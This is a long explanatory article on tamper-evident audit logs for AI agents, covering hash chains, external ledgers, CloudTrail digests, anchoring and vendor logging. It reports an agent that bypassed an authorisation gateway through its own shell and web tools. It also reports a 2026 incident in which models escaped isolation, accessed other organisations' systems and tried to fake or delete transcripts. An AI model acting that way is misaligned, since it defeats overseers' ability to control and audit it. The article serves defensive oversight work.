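*aiAuthZ* applies this separation to decisions about tool calls. A gateway on another machine decides whether to allow each call and logs the decision. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so it cannot alter the log. However, the gateway can only log calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs, the developer left the programs' own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the action did not appear in the gateway's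 log.

### A hash chain over a false log

If the harness writes a false log, because of a bug or because someone has changed its code, the lock preserves the false version. In Dai and colleagues' test of the coding agent aider, the hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

The tasks were small programming jobs lasting at most seven minutes. Some came from the researchers' own versions of real software failures, and others came from a standard coding benchmark.

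The researchers' ledger was an outside log that aider could not write to. For each run, a relay between aider and the model saved every request and reply to the ledger, and other software recorded every process that started and every file that changed.

A program then compared the ledger with aider's log. It treated anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in aider's log as a fabrication. In one run, aider's log ended with a statement that the tests had passed. The ledger had nothing after the model's reply, so the program reported the statement as a fabrication.

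Hash chains can detect changes to finished entries. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain computed with a secret key on logs of ten entries. The test altered the logs in five ways, such as changing a field, removing an entry or forging a hash, and repeated each 100 times. The check detected all 500 alterations.

Dai and colleagues also asked two language models whether aider's logs were faithful. One model flagged all 14 logs that contained an invented sentence, and the other flagged 11 of them. The models did far worse with omissions. Of the 14 logs with a missing reply, one model flagged 7 but also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs, and the other flagged 8 but also flagged 11 of 14 honest logs. Unlike an invented sentence, which can look odd, a missing reply may leave nothing for a reader to notice.

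The score of 28 out of 28 comes from the easiest of the researchers' tests. They planted the errors themselves, in one harness that handles a task in a single exchange with the model. They also assumed that the person running the ledger was honest and that the harness could reach the model only through the relay.

In a harder test, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The ledger's record of model traffic therefore contained the false result. But its record of processes still showed that the test program had ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If the retailer's harness sent the model a false supervisor approval for the refund, a copy of the model traffic would contain the same false approval. The accountants would need a record from the approval system itself.

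The researchers also gave a language model the checking rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the run passed. The researchers then changed the check so that each sentence in the ledger could match only one in the log, and it caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

Another weakness, which is harder to repair, is that the ledger lacks the result of a run's last tool call. That result never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only an exit code showing whether the process succeeded. For a refund agent, the missing result might be the payment firm's confirmation.

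CloudTrail's data events can partly substitute for the ledger, but they would reveal a missing refund more readily than a false reason for one.

### Why an intact log can't prove that nothing is missing

Suppose the retailer claims that a supervisor approved every refund above 1,000 dollars in December, and the harness log shows two such refunds, both approved. The log would be identical, including its hashes, if the agent had also paid the 4,800 dollars without approval and the harness hadn't logged that payment. Someone who reads only that log therefore can't tell whether the claim is true.

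Zhao turns this argument into a proof. If the same records fit both a month in which the claim is true and a month in which it is false, a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must call the claim undecidable. Signatures, hash chains and external anchors don't change this, because a payment the harness never logged leaves them all unchanged.

The claim is easier to refute than to support. One refund above 1,000 dollars without an approval refutes it, if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the accountants need a record that would include any refund the harness left out, such as the payment firm's books, and they have to find an approval for every large payment in it.

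Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. The accountants can check that the logged refunds happened by looking for each one in the payment firm's books. To check that the harness log is complete, they have to start with the payment firm's books and look for each payment in the log. Only this second comparison would lead them to a 4,800-dollar refund missing from the log.

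Zhao's proof assumes that the company may omit actions from its log but never invents them. Half of the 28 false logs in the aider experiment break that assumption. Invented actions don't make it easier to support a claim from the log alone, but they make refuting one harder, because the accountants must first establish that the offending refund happened. They can also use the payment firm's books to establish that.

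### A deployer that falsifies its own record

The retailer has more ways to falsify the record than anyone else in the table. It controls the harness, the trail and the retention period, and it decides which files an outsider receives. But under a compliance lock, even its root user can't erase the log that arrived at 14:48 without closing the account. The retailer also can't backdate a replacement, because S3 sets the creation time, so a log uploaded in January has a January date. To replace the log without the original remaining in storage, the retailer would have had to act within a minute of the refund, which nobody disputed until a week later.

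A retailer that expected disputes could have its harness write "approved by supervisor" next to every large refund, whether or not one had approved it. The lock would protect the false entries just as it protects true ones. The retailer could also avoid keeping evidence by leaving data events off or choosing a 30-day retention period.

The retailer could also hand over only part of a log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, warns that cutting off the end of a hash chain leaves a valid chain. In the toy log, removing the last refund, of 35 dollars, leaves two entries with the correct hashes, 20 and 40. To detect the cut, the customer's expert would need the latest hash or the number of entries from somebody other than the retailer.

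CloudTrail's digests have the same weakness if the retailer chooses which ones to provide. A set that ends at 15:01:31 on the day of the refund could pass every check and still leave out whatever happened afterwards. The expert should ask for the digests up to the present and confirm that there is one for every hour. For the harness log, the expert should ask for read access to the bucket, because a downloaded file doesn't show whether an earlier version exists.

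## Why do they fail against the cloud provider, and what can a deployer add?

A compliance-mode lock and a chain of signed digests restrict everyone who works through the retailer's account, including its own management. They don't restrict AWS, which runs the account, the lock and CloudTrail. The argument has five premises:

1. AWS's software writes CloudTrail's record of each event, and AWS's clocks supply the times.
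2. AWS holds the private keys that sign the digests.
3. AWS publishes the public keys with which customers check the signatures.
4. AWS's software enforces the storage lock, sets each file's creation time, and answers every request to list or read a file.
5. The checks that CloudTrail and S3 offer use only these records, times, keys and answers.

Therefore, AWS could write a different history of the $4,800 refund that would pass every check AWS offers. How likely AWS is to do this is a separate question. Microsoft and Google could also rewrite their audit logs, and they wouldn't need to re-sign anything because those logs have no comparable signatures.

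The third premise matters if AWS destroys its old private keys, because until then it can sign anything with them. Suppose AWS destroyed December's private key in January. It could no longer re-sign December's digests with that key, but it could sign them with a new one and publish the matching public key as December's. A customer who had saved the real public key in December would notice the substitution, but one who first asked for the key in March would have nothing to compare it with.

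The fifth premise is the one a deployer can change, by keeping something outside AWS.

### Rewriting a week of digests

Suppose that on the afternoon of 8 December, a week after the refund, AWS wanted to remove the call to the refund function from CloudTrail's records. The call is in the log file that CloudTrail delivered at 14:51 on 1 December, and digest B lists that file's hash. Changing the file would affect every digest from B onwards:

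| Digest | What would change | Result of a later check |
|---|---|---|
| A (ends 14:01:31) | Nothing | Valid |
| B (ends 15:01:31) | The hash of the log file, and B's own signature | Valid |
| C (ends 16:01:31) | The hash and signature of B, and C's own signature | Valid |
| Each later digest | The hash and signature of the one before, and its own signature | Valid |

By 15:01:31 on 8 December, CloudTrail would have delivered 168 digests after B. AWS would need 169 new signatures for that Region, which an ordinary computer can produce in about a second. If the accountants then ran validate-logs for the afternoon of the refund, the command would show 3 of 3 digests and 36 of 36 log files as valid, the same result as for untouched files.

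The S3 lock would not help the accountants, because AWS's software controls which versions of a file they see. That software can already delete locked files, and does so 90 days after a customer closes its account.

For a rewrite to be convincing, AWS would have to create new signatures and also change its 90-day event history, any log the refund function itself wrote, and the usage figures behind the retailer's bill. It could not change the payment firm's books, the customer's bank statement, or any log file the retailer had already downloaded.

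### Infeasible for whom?

According to AWS, its algorithms make it "computationally infeasible to modify, delete or forge CloudTrail log files without detection". Whether that is true depends on who is doing the forging:

| Who | What an undetected change to digest B would take |
|---|---|
| An employee of the retailer, or an intruder in its account | Breaking RSA, or making a different file with the same SHA-256 hash |
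| A thief who has stolen AWS's signing key | Permission to write to the bucket, and a way around any lock |
| An AWS engineer | Access to the signing system and to customers' files |
| AWS as a company | A decision to do it |

Only the first of these faces a computational obstacle. AWS's internal permissions stop an engineer, but nothing technical stops the company. The sentence would be accurate if it ended "for anyone who can't use our private key".

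Other signing systems have the same limit. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a prototype that seals the record of an agent's run with a signature and an outside timestamp. The paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

### Five ways a provider's record can go wrong

A provider's record may be wrong because the company or an employee rewrote it, an intruder altered it, a government ordered a change, or something failed by accident. Some of these causes are discovered far more often than others.

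There appears to be no public case of a large cloud provider deliberately rewriting a customer's logs. This is only slightly reassuring, because a customer who relied on the provider's own checks would not have noticed the change.

Public examples of providers being legally compelled to tamper with logs are also lacking. A court or agency could in principle order a provider to delete a record, or to leave an official search out of the customer's log, and forbid it to tell anyone. The more familiar kind of order, which requires a provider to hand over data, does not change the log.

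The closest case to a rogue employee at a cloud provider comes from Opexus, a smaller US contractor that hosted databases for federal agencies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a dismissed employee deleted about 96 of these databases in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that about a minute after deleting a Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. CyberScoop reports that he also asked how to clear all event and application logs from a Windows server. The Record cites a Bloomberg report that some agencies permanently lost every public-records request they had received over several days. If so, nobody outside Opexus had a usable copy of those requests.

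The best-documented break-in is the theft of a Microsoft signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The group signed its own login tokens with the stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it work for business and government accounts too.

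The State Department detected the break-in through an alert that its staff had written for a log available only to customers of a premium service. Microsoft hadn't noticed the break-in until the department reported it. Microsoft then worked out that the group had forged the tokens with a stolen key. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by the time of the review it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

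The stolen key signed login tokens, not logs, but the theft shows that a large provider can lose a signing key and not notice for a long time. If somebody stole a CloudTrail key, signatures alone would no longer distinguish real digests from forged ones. A storage lock would still help, because the thief would have the key but not AWS's control over S3.

Honest failure has the most examples. Business Insider quotes Microsoft's notice to customers about a bug in the internal programs that upload log data to the company's logging platform. Some of these programs malfunctioned from 2 to 19 September 2024, and customers lost part of their logs. The affected products included Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which companies use to detect attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft fixed the problem by reversing a change to the service and found no link to an attack. Microsoft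 said it had notified all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been notified.

Another logging failure had ended a few weeks earlier. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) reproduces a Microsoft notice about logins that require a second proof of identity, such as a code. From 19 June to 29 July 2024, a configuration change caused some customers' sign-in logs to omit the final error result of some attempts. A missing field is harder to notice than a missing day, and it can be just as damaging if a dispute depends on it.

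### Reasons to trust the provider anyway

Large providers divide power among their staff, so one person can't easily change a log, sign it and replace the stored file. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gives a rare description of such controls. Employees who work on Microsoft's production systems undergo background checks and use dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware login tokens. They get access only when they need it, and they can't use email or browse the web from those systems.

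These measures make a lone rogue employee much less dangerous, but they failed in this case. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that operational errors let the key leave the secure signing environment, and that the group then reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft has no logs showing the theft because it did not keep them long enough.

Outside audits give customers some evidence that such controls exist. An auditor typically tests a sample of a provider's controls over some months. The audit can reveal that too many engineers have access to signing keys, but it can't show that a particular retailer's log for 1 December is genuine. Routine audits also don't catch every weakness. After the key theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the US government update its programme for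 authorising cloud services and add special reviews after serious incidents.

Reputation is a stronger safeguard against deliberate forgery. If customers learned that AWS had forged one log, they would have reason to doubt all the others, and AWS would lose far more than it could gain from a disputed refund. But concern for reputation can also make a company slow to admit a mistake. In September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It acknowledged to the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Reputation also deters forgery only if somebody can detect it, so it better protects customers who keep their own evidence.

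The most persuasive reply is that a cloud provider usually has no motive to tamper with the logs. AWS has no stake in whether a supervisor approved a retailer's refund, so its signed digests are good evidence in a dispute between the retailer and a customer or employee.

### When the provider is a party to the dispute

That changes if the retailer blames AWS. Suppose the agent ran on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, and the retailer claims that a platform fault turned a $480 refund into $4,800. AWS would then be defending itself against that claim with records that it wrote, signed and stored. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that CloudTrail's digests depend on trust in AWS and lose their value when AWS is a party to the dispute.

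AWS would hardly risk its reputation over the 4,320-dollar difference on a single refund. But a platform fault can affect many customers at once. If the same fault had caused this difference on 10,000 refunds, the total would be 43.2 million dollars, and AWS would hold the records of all of them. Forging those records would still be reckless. A more realistic concern is that AWS would decide which internal records to look for, how long to keep them and how to explain a gap.

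The problem is worse when one company supplies the model, runs the machines and keeps the transcripts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* is motivated by such a case from 2026. OpenAI reported that models had escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and gained access to other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some agents tried to fake, edit or delete the transcripts that investigators would later need, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. A copy of the transcripts outside OpenAI's systems would have been useful even if OpenAI was honest.

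### Keeping a hash outside the cloud

The remedy is to anchor the digests with a party outside the provider's control. Once an hour, a program that the retailer runs outside AWS computes the SHA-256 hash of the newest digest and sends the hash to that party.

Storage space is not an obstacle to keeping the hashes. A SHA-256 hash occupies 32 bytes, so a year of hourly hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes, plus some space for dates and signatures.

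One hash an hour is enough because each digest contains the previous digest's hash, so the newest hash covers all earlier digests in that chain and the log files they list. In the toy log of refunds, an outsider who had noted the last hash, 15, could likewise detect a change from 4,800 to 480, even if AWS recomputed every later hash.

CloudTrail's digests don't cover the harness log, so the retailer needs to hash that log too. It can join the two hashes, hash the result and still send only 32 bytes.

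Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a more flexible structure for agents with many actions. Their recorder groups log entries into epochs, for example of 100 entries each. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The recorder then links the epochs:

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ∥ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

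Here M<sub>t</sub> is the root of the current epoch's tree, R<sub>t−1</sub> is the value anchored for the previous epoch, ∥ means concatenation, and H is the hash function. The recorder sends the outside party only R<sub>t</sub> and a reference to the previous value.

The tree lets the retailer prove that one entry belongs to an anchored log without showing the others. For 100 entries, the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The customer's expert could check the $4,800 entry without seeing anyone else's refund. The recorder can also encrypt each entry with a separate key, so the retailer can reveal three entries out of a thousand to an auditor and keep the rest encrypted.

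#### A copy as well as a hash

If AWS lost the refund log, an anchor would prove only that some log had existed, so the retailer also needs a full copy outside AWS, at least of the logs that may matter in a dispute.

A copy alone has the opposite weakness. If the retailer's copy shows 480 dollars and AWS's version shows 4,800, AWS can say that the retailer edited its copy. An anchor from 1 December shows which version existed then, because only that version will match it.

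AWS's own signature can serve the same purpose for CloudTrail's files. Suppose the retailer saves every digest, with its signature, on a computer outside AWS. If AWS later produces a different digest B for the same hour, both digests will have valid AWS signatures. The retailer can't have made either, so AWS would have to explain the discrepancy. The saved digest would also authenticate the retailer's copies of the log files it lists. The harness log has no AWS signature, so it still needs an anchor.

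### What an anchor exposes, and when

Suppose the retailer anchors the newest digest at five minutes past each hour. The refund call happened at 14:47, its log file arrived at 14:51, and digest B followed at 15:01:31. The retailer would then anchor digest B at 15:05. In the 18 minutes between the call and the anchoring, AWS could have changed the record without contradicting any anchor. After 15:05, a changed digest B would no longer match the anchor.

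The window is longer for a log file that arrives just after a digest's cut-off, because it waits about an hour for the next digest. Anchoring CloudTrail's digests more often would not help, because CloudTrail produces only one an hour, but the retailer can anchor its harness log as often as it likes.

| What happens | Does the anchor expose it? |
|---|---|
| AWS rewrites the refund call a week later and re-signs the digests | Yes |
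| A thief re-signs old digests with a stolen AWS key | Yes |
| AWS gives the retailer one version and a court another | Yes, because at most one version matches |
| AWS loses the log after the anchor | The loss is obvious anyway; the anchor can't restore the text |
| Somebody changes the record before the anchor | No |
| A fault drops the call before CloudTrail writes it | No |
| The harness records an approval that nobody gave | No |

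The last two rows are permanent limits. An anchor preserves a log whether or not it is true, and it can't include an event that nobody recorded. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. If Microsoft's customers had anchored their logs hourly in September 2024, the anchors would have matched the incomplete logs. Anchors therefore help least with honest failure, the category with the most documented cases.

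Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured how much of an agent's activity his prototype, NovaFabric, captured. It recorded every expected model call and every tool call made through a common protocol, but only about 65% of all the types of evidence that each of ten test scenarios should have produced. Such a record can have a valid signature and timestamp even though about a third of the expected evidence is missing.

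Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which alterations their own system could detect. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and also created ten forks, in which a log splits into two versions with a shared beginning. A hash chain alone detected all ten reorderings, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no entry follows it. The Merkle tree detected those changes. Neither detected any of the forks, because each version was consistent with itself. With anchors, the check detected all ten forks.

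The test used artificial logs, and its results follow almost directly from the design, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The fork results matter most because a provider that rewrites its digests creates a fork.

An anchor's date proves that a log existed by that time, not when the events in it took place. If the retailer sends its hashes late, it has more time to change the log first. Somebody outside the company should therefore check that the anchors arrive on schedule, and would also notice if an outage had interrupted them.

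### Where to keep the anchor

#### A second cloud

The simplest place for an anchor is a locked bucket at another large provider. The retailer could run a small program on Google Cloud that fetches each digest from AWS and stores its hash, or the whole file, under a retention lock. AWS would then need Google's help to hide a rewrite. Google sets the creation times, so the retailer can't backdate an anchor either.

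The retailer controls both accounts and could close the second one. An outsider also needs permission to read the bucket and has to trust Google's lock and clock, which seems reasonable to ask in a dispute between the retailer and AWS.

#### A timestamping authority

A timestamping authority is a company or public body that receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It never sees the log. The usual format is RFC 3161, an internet standard that NovaFabric uses. The signed result is called a token, and anyone with the authority's certificate can check it without access to the retailer's systems.

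The authority could sign a false time, but it has no connection to the refund and presumably no reason to do so. A greater weakness is that the retailer keeps the tokens. It could get genuine tokens for two versions of a log on the same afternoon and later show only the version that suits it.

A public transparency log reduces this risk by listing every hash it receives in an append-only Merkle tree. Its operator could still show different lists to different people, so NovaFabric's design for its own log has independent witnesses sign each new state of the list. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have agreed on one in advance.

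#### A public ledger

A public blockchain such as Ethereum suits parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust. Many independent computers keep the ledger, and anybody can read it. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, each anchor includes the sender's identity and an epoch number, so anyone can see if a sender posts two conflicting anchors.

This works only if the retailer has published its identity on the ledger beforehand. Otherwise, it could send two histories under two identities and later reveal only one. The ledger holds only hashes, so the parties must also agree on who keeps the log itself and who may see it.

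The researchers measured the cost of 100 anchors on a test network. Each anchor used 91,800 units of gas, the unit such networks use to charge for work. They projected dollar costs for 100,000 log entries, assuming certain prices and one entry per second. The cheaper option is a rollup, a network that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum.

| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on a rollup | Cost on Ethereum itself |
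|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

At the same assumed prices, the retailer's 8,760 hourly anchors would cost about 20 dollars a year on a rollup and about 60,000 dollars on Ethereum itself. Anchoring once a day on Ethereum would cost about 2,500 dollars a year. Only the gas figure was measured, and the dollar amounts are estimates because fees on these networks fluctuate.

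The extra work for the agent is small. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing an anchor took up to about 30 milliseconds, which is still far shorter than a typical call to a language model. The researchers ran these tests on one computer with simulated agents. A replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed the same pattern.

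NovaFabric's tests show a different source of overhead, collecting records centrally. With 314 machines in ten regions, its collection service lost nothing, but it accepted only about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took 27 seconds or more. A single retailer's refund agent would probably send far fewer than 62 requests a second. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* reports no measurements.

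#### A ledger that a cloud provider runs

Microsoft designed Azure confidential ledger to be an anchor that even Microsoft can't alter. According to Microsoft, each ledger runs as at least three identical copies, which must agree on every entry. Each copy runs in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that hides its data from the rest of the machine and can prove which software it is running. In March 2025, Microsoft cut the price to about $3 a day, or roughly $1,100 a year. It also reported that the ledger had passed two standard security audits.

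If the design works as described, Microsoft would run the ledger without being able to rewrite it, so the argument from the start of this section would not apply. The weak point is physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) discusses TEE.fail, an attack in which someone inserts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and also takes over the operating system. The researchers who developed it used it to extract a key from an Intel enclave, which let them sign false proofs about what software an enclave was running.

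*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's position that its enclaves are not meant to protect against such physical attacks. But a cloud provider owns the machines and employs the people who can open them, and Schneier points out that enclaves are supposed to address exactly this threat. The attack means that a customer in a dispute with Microsoft still has to trust Microsoft to control access to its own buildings. It does not show that anyone has tampered with Azure's ledger.

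This hardly matters for a retailer on AWS, because Microsoft is not a party to its dispute and the ledger serves as a second cloud with additional protection. A retailer on Azure would be safer with an anchor outside Azure.

The customer can also delete the ledger, and Microsoft can't recover it. The retailer should therefore store the receipts for its entries elsewhere and give copies to anyone who may need them.

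| Place | Whom an outsider has to trust | Cost of hourly anchors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked bucket at a second cloud | The second provider | Negligible storage, plus a small program | The retailer can close the account |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Depends on the authority | The retailer can hide unwelcome tokens |
| Public ledger | No single company | About $20 a year on a rollup, at assumed prices | The retailer must publish its identity in advance |
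| Azure confidential ledger | Microsoft's enclaves and buildings | About $1,100 a year | The retailer can delete the ledger |

For most retailers on AWS, a locked bucket at a second cloud is probably the best choice because it can hold the full logs as well as the hashes. A timestamp from an outside authority would be sensible to add for logs likely to end up in court.

#### When a ledger closes

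An anchor has to last as long as any dispute it may help settle, and cloud services don't always last that long. AWS used to sell a ledger database, the Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB), which kept a verifiable history of every change. Willison (2024) noticed that on 18 July 2024 AWS had announced the shutdown in the product's release history and apparently nowhere else. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* gives the closing date as 31 July 2025, about six years after the launch, which is less than the seven years that some European investment firms have to keep their records.

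AWS suggested that customers move to Aurora PostgreSQL, an ordinary database service. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, objects that Aurora offers detailed audit logs but no cryptographic way to verify them. Vanhove works for Microsoft and was promoting a competing product, but the objection is relevant to anyone who used QLDB to prove that records were unchanged.

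A company can protect itself by keeping its hashes, receipts and public keys as ordinary files in more than one place. For example, if a timestamping authority closes, people can still check its old tokens as long as somebody has kept its certificate.

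## How do agent platforms protect their logs today?

The retailer controls its refund agent's harness, so it can send the log to a locked bucket and keep an anchor elsewhere. Many companies instead use agents inside a product that another company runs, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot. The product's operator then writes the fullest log, and the deployer can lock or anchor only what the operator lets it download.

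Most of the special logging that AI companies sell is for products that a customer's own employees use. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform covers ChatGPT on its Enterprise and Edu plans. Anthropic's Compliance API covers chats and agent sessions on its Claude Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the Compliance API leaves out prompts and replies from a company's own software that calls Claude with an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer. If the retailer had built its refund agent that way, Anthropic's compliance records would not include its customer's complaint or the 4,800 dollars.

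Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell services for building agents, and those services use the clouds' ordinary logs. The table is based on the companies' documentation as of early December 2026. "None documented" means the company describes no signature that a customer could check.

| Record | Contents | On by default? | Kept for | Who can delete it | Signature | Export to locked storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
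| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | ChatGPT conversations, administrator actions, logins, use of the coding agent Codex | Comes with Enterprise and Edu plans | 30 days | No documented way for customers to delete log events | None documented | Yes, by download |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | Logins, changes to settings, actions on chats and files, but not their text | No | 6 years | No documented way for customers | None documented | Yes, by download |
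| Anthropic transcripts of sessions on users' machines | Prompts, replies, tool calls | No | 6 years, or the customer's own period | They expire under the customer's retention setting | None documented | Yes, by download |
| Amazon Bedrock calls in CloudTrail | Caller, time, model | Most model calls yes, agent calls no | 90 days in the event history; in a trail, as long as the customer likes | History: no user. Trail: users with permission over the bucket | Yes, for a trail's files | Yes, directly |
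| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore traces and gateway logs | Reasoning, tool calls | Partly | As the customer sets | Users with permission over the storage | None documented | Gateway logs directly |
| Microsoft Purview Audit (Copilot and agents) | User, agent, time, files opened, but not the text | Yes for large companies | 180 days, or up to 10 years with extra licences | Administrators can shorten the period for future records | None documented | Yes, by export |
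| Google Cloud Logging | Changes to settings; access to data if switched on; whatever the agent writes | Partly | 30 days in an ordinary log bucket, or up to 3,650 | Users with permission, until somebody locks the log bucket | None documented | Yes, or lock the log bucket itself |

### What the logs contain

Anthropic extended its logs to agents in 2026. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced beta transcripts for the coding agent Claude Code and the office-work agent Cowork. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the Claude Code transcripts to 11 August. By December, the transcripts also covered Claude's browser extension and its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs.

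Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that for sessions on a user's machine, Anthropic's servers assemble the transcript from the requests that the agent sends to the model. Claude Code also keeps its own transcript in plain text on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default according to Anthropic. The deployer therefore has two records written by different systems. Anyone who can edit files on the developer's machine can change the local transcript, but Anthropic's copy would still contain the original. Anthropic's copy works much like the ledger that Dai and colleagues kept between harness and model, and both lack the result of the last tool call if that result is never sent back to the model.

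The transcripts also omit the model's thinking and replace the system prompt, which usually contains standing instructions, with a marker. If a company put its rule about supervisor approval there, nobody could tell from the transcript whether the agent had received it. A rule in one of Claude Code's project instruction files would appear, because Claude Code sends those files as ordinary user text. Anthropic cuts each tool input and text result to 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests more, so an archive program should request a higher limit.

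The Compliance API doesn't return transcripts of Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, use an API key, or reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Two developers at one company could therefore give the same agent the same task, and the API might return a transcript for only one of them. A deployer that relies on these transcripts needs to know how its staff run Claude Code.

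Microsoft records use of its Copilot assistants, and of agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, in an audit log called Purview Audit. An entry includes the user, the time, the agent's name and version, and the files it opened. For each message, the entry includes an identifier, whether it was a prompt or a reply, and a flag for attempts to get around the model's safety rules, but not the text. The text is stored in the user's mailbox, according to *Control 1.7*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, and a company needs other Microsoft tools to retrieve it. Someone with only the audit log could see when an agent opened the refund policy, but not what the employee had asked.

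AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* states that CloudTrail logs the common types of model call on Bedrock by default, as management events. Calls to a ready-made Bedrock agent are data events, which the customer has to switch on. Even if the retailer had never switched on data events, CloudTrail could show that its agent's account called a model several times around 14:47. AWS's sample entry names the model but includes neither the prompt nor the reply.

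Those entries are easy to miscount. When a model streams its reply, CloudTrail records one event for the call and another, with the token count, when the reply ends. Five streamed calls therefore produce ten management events under the same event name, and someone comparing them with the harness log could wrongly conclude that the harness had dropped five calls. Counting only the events marked AwsApiCall gives the correct number of calls.

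According to AWS's guidance, AgentCore captures an agent's reasoning and tool calls automatically, but users need a one-time setup in CloudWatch before they can view the traces. AWS also notes that users must separately enable logs for an agent's memory.

Logging on Azure also takes some setup. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* tells customers to configure logging separately for Azure's AI services, its OpenAI models and Copilot Studio, because each has its own mechanism. An agent on Google Cloud can write to Cloud Logging like any other program there.

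Many developers also use a tracing tool such as LangSmith or Langfuse, which records model and tool calls for debugging. A trace is often the most readable account of what an agent did. But it is built from what the developer's software sends, so it can have the same omissions and false entries as a harness log. Langfuse is open source, and if a company runs it on its own servers, the company's database administrator can change the traces.

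### How long the records last

Suppose an entry about the refund had gone into several of these logs on 1 December 2026. OpenAI would delete it on 31 December. Microsoft would keep it until 30 May 2027 under Purview's 180-day default, and Anthropic would keep an activity record until December 2032. All three records would still exist when the accountants asked a week later, but only Anthropic's would remain if a lawsuit began after 18 months.

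Microsoft lets customers change how long it keeps their own records, from seven days to ten years depending on their licences. Only an administrator with a particular role can make this change. Microsoft fixes each record's expiry when the record enters the log, so a change affects only later records. Shortening the default retention period on S3 has the same effect.

*Control 1.7* warns of an exception: Microsoft keeps records of activity by software identities, as opposed to people, for exactly one year, and no retention policy can extend this. If a brokerage's agent has its own software identity, the firm has to export those records within the year to meet a three-year retention requirement.

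If an administrator shortens the retention period for sessions on users' machines, Anthropic's API immediately stops returning older messages. Some of these messages may still exist, because Anthropic stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message, but the customer can't retrieve them while the shorter setting applies. The Activity Feed records the change to the setting. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, chats that disappear because of a retention policy leave no deletion entry, so an investigator who can't find a chat should look for changes to the policy.

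Anyone with the right kind of access key can also immediately and permanently delete chats, files and projects through the Compliance API. Calls to the API leave log entries that identify the key. Session transcripts are safer from key holders because the API gives customers read-only access to them.

Who can delete a session depends on where it runs. A Cowork session on an employee's laptop stays in Anthropic's records for six years by default. A session started on the web or a phone runs in Anthropic's cloud, has no default retention period, and disappears from the API if the employee deletes it. To keep these cloud sessions, a company has to download them before the employee deletes them.

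### What "immutable" means

Vendors use "immutable" for three different protections: the lack of any way to edit a record, a storage lock, and a signature that exposes changes.

OpenAI describes the events in its platform as "immutable, append-only", using "immutable" in its weakest sense. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), in an update from December 2025, describes "immutable, time-windowed" log files, each covering a fixed stretch of time. It documents neither a storage lock nor a signature. The description is probably accurate for customers, who cannot edit the files on OpenAI's systems.

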